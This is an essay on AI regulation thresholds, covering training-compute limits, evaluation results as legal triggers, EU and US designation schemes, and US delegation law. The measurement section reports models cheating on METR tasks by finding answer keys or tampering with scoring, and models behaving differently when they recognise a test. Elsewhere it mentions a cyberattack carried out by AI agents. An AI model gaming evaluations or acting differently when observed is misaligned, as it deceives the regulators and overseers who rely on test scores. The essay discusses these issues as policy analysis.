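Training compute is the computation a developer uses to train a model. It does not include inference compute, which the model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and it often does better with more inference compute.

At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10^14 operations to give a direct answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10^16, a hundred times as much. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that training compute is a poor measure for reasoning models and that models with identical capabilities may end up under different rules.

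Adding inference compute to the count would be difficult. Developers can't estimate it before training because it depends on how customers use the model after release, and the same model may use a thousand times more compute on one task than on another.

Developers can also use inference to produce training data. They can have an existing model attempt a difficult problem many times, keep the correct solutions and train a new model on them. Much of the computation then happens before the new model's training begins. As with distillation, the Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used to train the older model. SB 53 has no explicit rule on generated data.

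A developer can also use AI agents to run experiments and improve its training methods. These experiments can fall outside the Commission's count, yet they could raise g and so make every fixed threshold outdated sooner. Advisers to California's governor recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). This disclosure would help officials judge how quickly a threshold is becoming outdated, though it would not show whether any particular model is dangerous.

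### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In October 2026, where to set the threshold became a public argument. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill on frontier AI safety. The draft set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the number in the state laws.

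David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the day after the news broke. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that compliance costs would burden small firms more than rich laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also pointed out that the leading models are associated with roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25.

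The objection about small firms is weaker today than Sacks suggests. Anthropic says it based the bill on its policy framework of June 2026, which adds a financial condition to the compute threshold. The framework covers only developers whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill keeps this condition, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget could train a model with well over 10^25 FLOP and remain exempt. The research-budget test also covers laboratories that spend heavily but sell little, which the heavier duties in the state laws miss.

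Sacks has a better case about the future, because the dollar amounts are fixed too and more companies will pass them as the industry grows. The bill would also give officials little power to correct the numbers later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the bill's rulemaking provisions "almost nonexistent".

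The two sides disagree about what the threshold is for. At fourfold growth a year, the leading training runs used 10^25 operations a little over three years ago, so Sacks is right that a model of that size is no longer near the front. But if g is 3, a 10^25 model trained in 2026 is as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 2023, five times what Gemini Ultra used. A legislator who thought the best models of 2023 were dangerous enough to regulate would have good reason to cover the 2026 model.

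In December Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations. If this is true, the state laws' definition of a frontier model excludes most of the recent models from a leading developer. The claim calls for some caution because it is self-reported, gives no method, and supports the lower threshold his company is proposing. The choice of counting rule can also change a total severalfold. The claim is consistent with the figure of 10^27 for the leading models, since a developer could do a few very large runs and many smaller ones.

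This would affect only some of Anthropic's duties. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 once it begins a single training run above 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). However, the law requires developers to publish a transparency report before release only for frontier models, so a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not need one.

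Before California passed SB 53, an expert report commissioned by the governor advised against relying on compute alone. It recommended combining several factors, such as benchmark results and the number of commercial users, with thresholds that could change over time, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The legislature moved away from this advice when it amended the bill to answer opponents. A California State Assembly analysis lists the changes, which included dropping foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation.

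The state's Government Operations Agency reopened the question in November 2026 with a second report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. McCandlish cited it as support for not relying on the compute threshold alone. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the proposal as baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. But UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the standards as applying only to major developers. A law limited to major developers would still need a compute threshold or some other way to identify them, whereas a law covering every company would not. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

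A better compute threshold would not fix every gap in SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the cyberattack carried out by OpenAI's agents that summer. At least part of the reason is the law's definition of a reportable incident, which Jefferson Public Radio notes sets a high bar. The governor has asked for recommendations on adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have covered more models without making that kind of attack reportable.

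### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that a threshold could soon become obsolete. Smaller recent models often outperform larger, older ones, so a law based only on size may regulate the weaker model.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they reply that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose. They would use it as an initial filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and examine their models more closely. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safety measures a model needs. They would let developers drop a precaution imposed because of compute if it turned out to be unnecessary. They also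 doubt that any other indicator could serve as a filter this early in a model's life.

This works well when the threshold covers too many models, because a harmless model that exceeds it goes through some extra checks and then faces lighter duties. It works less well when the threshold misses dangerous models, since a model below it never reaches the second stage. Such misses become more common each year as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler expect this change to be gradual, which gives officials time to respond, but they can do so only if they have the power to lower the threshold or cover a model in some other way.

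*The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) describes this kind of failure in general terms. A legal rule often uses a proxy for its real purpose, and careless drafting or an unforeseen change in technology can make the proxy stop working. The rule then becomes ineffective or even counterproductive. The idea comes from AI safety research, where a system may do exactly what it is rewarded for without doing what its designers wanted. Similarly, a company that trains a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations can comply fully with SB 53 while creating the risk that the statute was meant to address.

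In the EU, the Commission could designate a dangerous model that fell below its threshold. In California, New York or Illinois, if test results showed that the 9 × 10^25 model could help someone build a biological weapon, officials would have to wait for the legislature to change the definition.

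## Evaluation results as legal triggers

A legislature could close that gap by attaching the duty to the test result. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a good evaluation should reveal it whether the developer used 10^24 or 10^26 operations to train the model. Distillation, better algorithms and long reasoning before an answer weaken the link between training compute and ability, but a test of the finished model captures their effects. Under the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. By that standard, a test result has a clear advantage over an operation count.

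An evaluation result is still a proxy. It records how one version of a model did on one set of tasks, with particular tools and a particular budget. Anyone applying the law has to infer from this what other people could do with the model.

### From a capability to a legal decision

Suppose a legislature is concerned about models that can break into a company's network without human help. If the statute doesn't define "break into" precisely, two testers could both follow it and measure different things. One might test whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a neglected server, which many amateurs can do, while the other tests whether it can find an unknown flaw in a well-defended server, which few professionals can do.

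Someone then has to choose the tasks. A hundred practice networks are a small sample of the real ones, and they are usually tidier and undefended, so a model could do well on them and fail against a bank's network. Tasks also leak, and if the solutions were in the model's training data, the score partly measures memorization.

The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. They can write better prompts, supply tools, allow more time or attempts, and fine-tune the model for the task. If they make little effort, the score is only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can therefore test with little effort, and an official would struggle to prove afterwards that more effort would have raised the score.

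The scoring rule turns attempts into a number. It must specify whether a break-in counts if it sets off an alarm, and whether one success in ten attempts is a pass or a fail. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since 22 independent attempts at that rate give a 90% chance of at least one success.

The threshold of this kind of trigger is a cut score, the result at which the duty takes effect. The test itself does not determine what that score should be. Testers often report the point at which a model succeeds half the time, but there is no reason to think danger begins there. To justify a particular cut score, a legislature would need to know how much more harm people can do with a model that scores 60% than with one that scores 40%.

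Finally, an official has to decide what follows from the score. Developers usually add safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, so the same model may score 70% without them and 5% with them. The law has to specify which version counts, whether a narrow result is enough, and whether the developer can ask for a second test.

### A model just below the cut score

Chance adds an error of its own. Imagine a law that covers any model able to complete at least half of all tasks of a certain kind. The tester draws 100 independent tasks and counts the successes. If a model's true success rate is 47%, the law should not cover it. But the number of successes varies from one draw to the next, with an average of 47 and a standard deviation of

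√(100 × 0.47 × 0.53) ≈ 5

A score of 50 is only 0.6 standard deviations above the average, so the model will reach it about three times in ten. The opposite error is nearly as common, since a model with a true rate of 53%, which the law should cover, scores below 50 about a quarter of the time.

| Tasks | Successes needed to trigger the duty | Chance of wrongly covering the 47% model | Chance of wrongly missing the 53% model |
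|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 31% | 24% |
| 400 | 200 | 12% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 55 | 7% | 62% |
| 100 | 45 | 69% | 4% |

Adding more tasks reduces both errors, but good tasks take a long time to write. If an expert needs a day to write and check each one, a set of 1,000 takes about four working years.

Adding a margin requires no extra testing, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. If the law requires 55 successes, it is unlikely to cover the 47% model by mistake, but it will usually miss the 53% model. This might suit a ban, where wrongly covering a model does the most damage. A trigger of 45 would suit a reporting duty, where wrongly covering a model does little harm. A law could also treat scores from 45 to 55 as undecided and require a larger test.

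These figures assume a single test. If a developer could run it three times with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, the 53% model would avoid the trigger 56% of the time. The figures also assume that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model passes or fails each group as a whole, the test is no more informative than one with 20 tasks. The 47% model would then cross the cut score almost half the time.

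### Three measurement problems from 2026

Much larger differences can come from the way testers set up and score a test. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model and handles its replies. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model keeps in view.

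If a law set the threshold at 80%, it would cover Astra when tested on one harness but not on the other, and adding more tasks would not settle which result should count. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like one, which makes sense for comparing developers. The higher score is better suited to a law about danger, because a capable user will also look for the best set-up. If a statute named the benchmark but not the harness, the tester's choice of harness could change the score by 37 percentage points.

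METR, a research group that measures how well AI systems work on their own, ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on the model, METR gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on whether it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, discarded them or accepted them as successes. A model might cheat by finding the answer key or tampering with the scoring program.

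If a law set its cut score at 40 hours, about a working week, the model would be exempt under the lowest figure and covered under the other two. Those two also exceed 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. Counting every cheated run as a failure lowers the score, so a model that cheats often could end up with lighter duties than one of equal skill that doesn't cheat. That would be perverse in a law concerned with loss of control, and a separate limit on the cheating rate would avoid it. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a score obtained without cheating may not reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use.

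The tasks themselves can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, using automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had checks that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page in September.

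Those percentages imply at least 82 faulty tasks out of 500. A model that repaired everything correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. A law with a 90% threshold could exempt this model and cover a weaker one that had memorised the expected repairs.

Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a new version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and left the hardest tier with 43 problems, down from 50. If a statute had named the original version in 2025, officials would now have to apply a test that its maker has replaced. If the statute had instead referred to whichever version was current, Epoch AI, a private organisation, could change who is bound by correcting errors in the benchmark. American constitutional law limits how far a legislature can hand such a choice to a private body.

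### Designation under the EU AI Act

The EU already gives test results legal effect. Under the AI Act, a model can be designated whatever its training compute, based on the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users. The criterion on evaluations mentions a model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks. The annex presumes high reach at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but it sets no passing or failing score for any test.

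The Commission's discretion suits weak evidence fairly well. The Commission can consider a borderline result alongside other tests and the model's reach, and it doesn't have to treat 49% and 50% differently. However, a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will be designated.

The developer's recourse is slow. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may still decline to reassess. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A later audit that exposed faulty tasks would probably count as a new reason, but a scoring mistake the developer already knew about would not, so it could only challenge the designation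 in the EU courts. The Commission, which applies the criteria in Annex XIII, can also update them by delegated act.

A provider whose model meets the compute threshold can also use benchmark results to contest the presumption, by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission, the extra duties end when it informs the provider that it accepts the argument. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that relies on a favourable test and puts off the duties while it waits for an answer therefore risks being in breach of them. The comparison also changes without anyone revising it, since a score that matched the best models in January may be well behind them by December.

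The Commission could go further and write a threshold score into the law. Article 51 still doesn't specify a benchmark, but Article 51(3) lets the Commission supplement benchmarks and indicators (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's research service, the JRC, coordinated a pool of experts to develop methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risk (JRC, 2025).

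The Commission's own pages do not confirm secondary reports that it designated a model in May 2026. On 25 November it published *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the panel's work without mentioning a designation or a qualified alert, the formal warning that can lead to one. The panel's members were only appointed in June, so an alert from them could not have prompted a decision in May. The Commission could have acted on its own initiative, but Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and any designated model should appear there.

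### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 comes closer to a cut score, although crossing it triggers no duty. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

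Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the classification of each model, or both. The order's only criterion is cyber capability, so a model would not be covered because of its skill in biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model.

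A participating developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It provides no appeal, creates no enforceable rights and requires officials to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

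The lack of an appeal does little harm while the scheme is voluntary, because a dissatisfied company can decline to take part. If Congress made the review compulsory and changed nothing else, officials could delay a release for a month based on a test that the company could neither see nor contest. Compulsory measures also exist alongside the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

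The framework that implements the order is not public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that officials had met their deadline but would not disclose the contents. A day later, people briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public and much of the industry do not know what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

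If this account is right, a model's cyber score does not by itself determine whether the framework covers it. A model that is as good at hacking as a covered one falls outside the framework if its developer lets anyone download it, even though officials could not then withdraw it. A model slightly behind the leaders may also fall outside, even if it can do serious damage. The Congressional Research Service warned in July, before the framework existed, that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage, that major developers might decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

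Keeping cyber tests secret stops developers from training on the tasks, which was one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified, and stops attackers from using them as instructions. But outsiders found many of that benchmark's faulty tasks because they could inspect them. With a classified test, the NSA would have to find its own mistakes. Whether secret criteria can legitimately bind anyone is a separate question.

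Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. This makes the results more relevant because testers see nearly the version that customers will use. But the government then finds a dangerous capability only after the developer has finished building the model.

### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

In California, companies set their own capability thresholds. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so a threshold that began as company policy can become legally enforceable.

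A company might commit in its framework to adding safeguards before release if a model completes at least 40% of the tasks in a named cyber test. If the model scores 43% and the company releases it without the safeguards, the company has broken the law. Another company that had made no such commitment could legally release an equally capable model.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law leaves them to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. One practical benefit is that when a benchmark proves faulty or becomes too easy, a company can replace it in its framework without waiting for a legislature.

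The weakness is that the developer controls almost every step, from defining the capability to making the decision. It can also change its framework as a model approaches the threshold, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also discourages precision, because companies that make clearer commitments take on more legal risk. The Attorney General can prove a breach much more easily if a company promised to act at 40% on a named test than if it promised to act when a model provides "significant" help to attackers.

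Publication limits this somewhat, since researchers and customers can compare frameworks and notice when a company weakens one. But SB 53 sets no minimum for the thresholds, so its trigger is only as effective as the company's own rule.

### Who runs the test

Developers can usually get the highest scores out of their models because they have the weights, the tools and staff who have worked with the model for months. They also have the most to lose from a high score. If a legal threshold relies on the developer's own test, the developer has a reason not to draw out the model's full capabilities, and this is hard to detect.

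A state body does not have this conflict of interest, but it needs staff and access. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers, and some of them asked about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Its evaluation unit has about 36 people, so it can't evaluate every model, but the possibility of an evaluation gives developers a reason to test honestly.

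Paid independent evaluators are a compromise. California created the first American rules for them on 9 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Mondaq. Only AB 1405 is compulsory. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Each report must state the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The state can remove auditors from the registry if they break the rules.

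SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of Independent Verification Organizations. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and can identify suitable metrics and methods. An executive order of 18 September brought the preparations forward, and the state must publish its criteria by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the general registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

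Neither law turns an evaluation result into a trigger. California does not require companies to get an audit before they do business, and no duty takes effect when a model scores badly. An audit under SB 813 has its main legal effect if someone sues over harm from an AI model, when the company's having had one is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but expects that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The benefit appears to depend on having the audit, whatever the auditor found, although a court could presumably consider the findings too.

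The independence rules address obvious conflicts of interest but leave a commercial one. A developer can choose auditors known for lenient findings, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. If an audit checks a company against its own framework, a company with a weak framework can also get a clean report. Illinois's law makes yearly audits mandatory, but that alone does not solve either problem.

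At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but raised concerns, and the office says its views may change as the field develops.

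An evaluator's independence can conflict with the access it needs to elicit a model's full capabilities. An evaluator with only a standard customer account will probably underestimate a model, and a law that relied on its score would miss dangerous models. One answer is embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The AI Office plans a workshop on this for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether embedded evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and incident records, and on what grounds a developer may delay or redact their findings. It also raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, since people who work alongside a company's staff for months may become less independent.

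When a legal trigger depends on evaluation results, an evaluator's right to publish them matters as much as access to the model. An evaluator might find that a model exceeds a cut score after the developer's own test put it below. If a confidentiality agreement prevents the evaluator from telling the regulator, only the developer's lower score has legal effect.

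## Delegating the power to revise under United States law

American courts have accepted legal triggers for over two centuries. At first they reasoned that the legislature makes the rule and an official only finds the fact on which it depends. In 1810 Britain and France were at war and seizing American ships. Congress directed the President to issue a proclamation if either country stopped. If the other did not follow within three months, an expired ban on its trade would revive. President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped, the ban on British goods came back, and officials seized a cargo that the brig Aurora had brought from Liverpool. The cargo's owner argued that Congress had let the President make law. In The Brig Aurora (1813), the Supreme Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law conditionally.

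Field v. Clark (1892) took this idea further. Congress had exempted sugar, coffee and some other goods from duty, but told the President to end the exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Congress had already fixed the duties that would then apply. The Court treated the President as an agent who ascertained an event, although deciding whether a foreign tariff is unreasonable takes much more judgement than determining whether a navy has stopped seizing ships.

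In J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to change a tariff rate set by statute. The Tariff Act of 1922 let him raise or lower a duty by up to half to offset the difference between production costs at home and in the main competing country. He raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the power because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for him to follow.

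The fact-finding justification covers the routine application of a compute trigger. If a statute applies above 10^26 FLOP and an official finds that a training run used 3 × 10^26, the legislature has already decided the legal consequences. The counting rule may leave the official some discretion, but the official does not change the threshold.

Moving the threshold to 10^25 is different because no event determines that number. Someone has to decide how much danger justifies the duties and how many harmless models they may cover. A legislature could avoid much of this judgment with a formula, for example by setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date. An official who applied that formula would have less discretion than the President had in Hampton. An official told to set the threshold where catastrophic risk begins is making policy, so Congress has to provide enough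 guidance for that choice.

### How much guidance Congress has to give

Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001) is the closest precedent for a power to revise a technical number. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. After the agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, industry groups objected that the Act gave no way to decide how clean the air had to be. Scientists knew of no safe level of ozone, so any limit above zero involved a choice about how much risk to accept.

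The Court upheld the power. It read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and said it had never required Congress to specify how much harm is too much. It also held that an agency can't make an unlimited power valid by promising to use it sparingly, because the limit has to come from the statute.

How much guidance Congress must give depends on how much power it delegates. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says Congress need not give any direction on minor technical terms but must give "substantial guidance" on rules that could affect the national economy. Even so, the paper calls this requirement easy to satisfy. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935.

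In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same doctrine to a levy. Telephone companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets the percentage every quarter, and the statute sets no maximum percentage. By six votes to three, the Court read the statute's word "sufficient" as a ceiling as well as a floor, so the FCC may not raise more than the subsidies require. The statute also describes who should benefit and what kinds of service qualify.

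The challengers had asked for a numerical cap or a fixed rate. The majority replied that the Court had never required one, and that such a rule would produce odd results, because a law with a cap too high to limit anything would be upheld while a law with real limits expressed in words would be struck down. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that Congress must itself set a tax rate or cap the sum, and that the statute's limits were weak because the FCC could keep widening what it subsidised.

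A power to revise a compute threshold would probably survive this test if the statute identified the danger and told the agency to cover the models that present it. A bare power to change the number "as appropriate" would be riskier. The dissenters would want more, though their argument in 2025 concerned a tax. Dissenting in Gundy v. United States (2019), Justice Gorsuch wrote that Congress must make "all the relevant policy decisions" and leave agencies only the details. A legislature worried about that view could name the dangerous capability in the statute and have the agency determine only the amount of compute at which models acquire it.

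### Express powers and major questions

Even when a delegation is valid, an agency has only the power Congress gave it. For forty years, under Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. But the Court recognised that a statute may expressly authorise an agency to define a term. In that case, judges check that the power is constitutional, determine its limits and ask whether the agency reasoned properly within them.

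*Legal Considerations* uses electric motors to illustrate the difference. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but did not expressly ask it to define them. The department's rule included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of one horsepower or more were not small, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today a court would more likely choose the reading it found better.

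The same could happen to a frontier AI statute. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If Congress enacted that wording and an agency announced that the equivalent for 2027 was 5 × 10^24, a developer could argue that the agency had no authority to publish a binding figure. An express power to update the compute figure would solve this, but it might not let the agency add a different indicator, such as a test result, once compute was no longer a useful one.

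If Congress sets a number in a statute and gives the agency no power to revise it, the agency cannot change it. The Clean Air Act required permits from sources emitting more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those thresholds made sense for ordinary pollutants, but greenhouse gases are emitted in far larger quantities, and the same thresholds would have covered millions of buildings and small businesses. For them, the EPA substituted a threshold of 100,000 tons. In Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not rewrite the statute's numbers, even to avoid an absurd result.

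Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance also needs clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), when it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. In *Defining "Frontier AI"* (2023), Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining the term could plausibly count as a major question in some regulatory contexts.

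A clause that expressly lets an agency lower a compute threshold provides most of the clear authorisation the doctrine requires. The legal risk grows with the size of the change. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would keep the law aimed at large general-purpose models. If the agency cut the threshold to 10^23, which hundreds of models already exceed, a court might doubt that Congress intended the power to update the figure to extend that far. Setting a minimum threshold in the statute would remove much of that doubt.

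The Court's decisions of 2026 have not replaced the intelligible-principle test. In February, the Court held six to three in Learning Resources v. Trump that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not include a power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three relied on an ordinary reading of the statute. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, also mentions a June 2026 decision that ended removal protections for agency officials. Under that decision, if Congress gave the power of revision to an expert commission to keep it out of politics, the President could dismiss commissioners who set a threshold he disliked.

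### What a revision has to survive

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed revision, take public comments, answer the significant ones, and publish a final rule with its reasons. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 for a major rule. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months.

Rulemaking is slow compared with AI development. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite agency estimates of six months to over four years for a rule, with internal averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be 8 times larger after 1.5 years and 128 times larger after 3.5. A threshold meant to follow the leading models could be badly outdated on the day it takes effect. Changing one number should take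 less time than writing a whole set of rules, but it can still attract a lot of opposition.

An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause" if following them would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 for an interim rule on advanced chips for China. Another agency used the exemption for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of some crops, because it couldn't predict the market and the weather a month ahead. Steady drift in a compute threshold is weaker grounds for the exemption, since officials can see it coming. Congress could instead write a shorter procedure into the statute, or let the agency act first and take comments afterwards.

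Anyone the final rule harms can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary. The usual test comes from Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). Regulators had dropped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags after deciding that the belts would provide little benefit, without considering whether to require airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data, connect them rationally to its choice, and consider the important aspects of the problem. Under FCC v. Fox (2009), an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better.

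Suppose a statute let an agency raise or lower the threshold to cover models that present catastrophic risk, and the agency proposed lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The agency would probably begin its justification with algorithmic progress. The range estimated by Ho and colleagues implies that a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would need between 6.7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP three years later, with a central estimate of 4.6 × 10^24. The proposed threshold is within that range.

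Opponents would reply that this estimate may not hold for dangerous skills. They could also point out that nobody had shown that danger began at 10^26 FLOP. The agency would therefore do better to test models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and show that some of them give real help with an attack the statute is meant to prevent.

The agency would also need to estimate the cost. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply that the change would roughly double the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028. Under *State Farm*, the agency should probably also consider obvious alternatives, such as 3 × 10^25, or 10^25 with an exemption for small companies. It would have to show that the evidence supports 10^25 and explain why it chose that figure over the alternatives. It wouldn't have to prove that 10^25 is the only right figure, because courts tend to defer to agencies' predictions on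 unsettled scientific questions.

An agency may find it hard to publish its evidence. Courts of appeals expect agencies to disclose the main technical studies behind a proposal in time for comment, but much of the data on compute and dangerous capabilities is commercially secret or classified. Opponents could easily challenge a rule that relied on an undisclosed test.

Congress can also cancel a final rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it, so rejecting a revised threshold could make the old one harder to change.

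### State law

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois keep the power to change the thresholds in their AI statutes, so none of these statutes raises the delegation problem today. It would arise if a state gave that power to an agency, as the last version of California's SB 1047 would have done in part. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have reset the bill's compute thresholds by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed its $100 million cost condition. State constitutions govern such delegations, and their rules vary.

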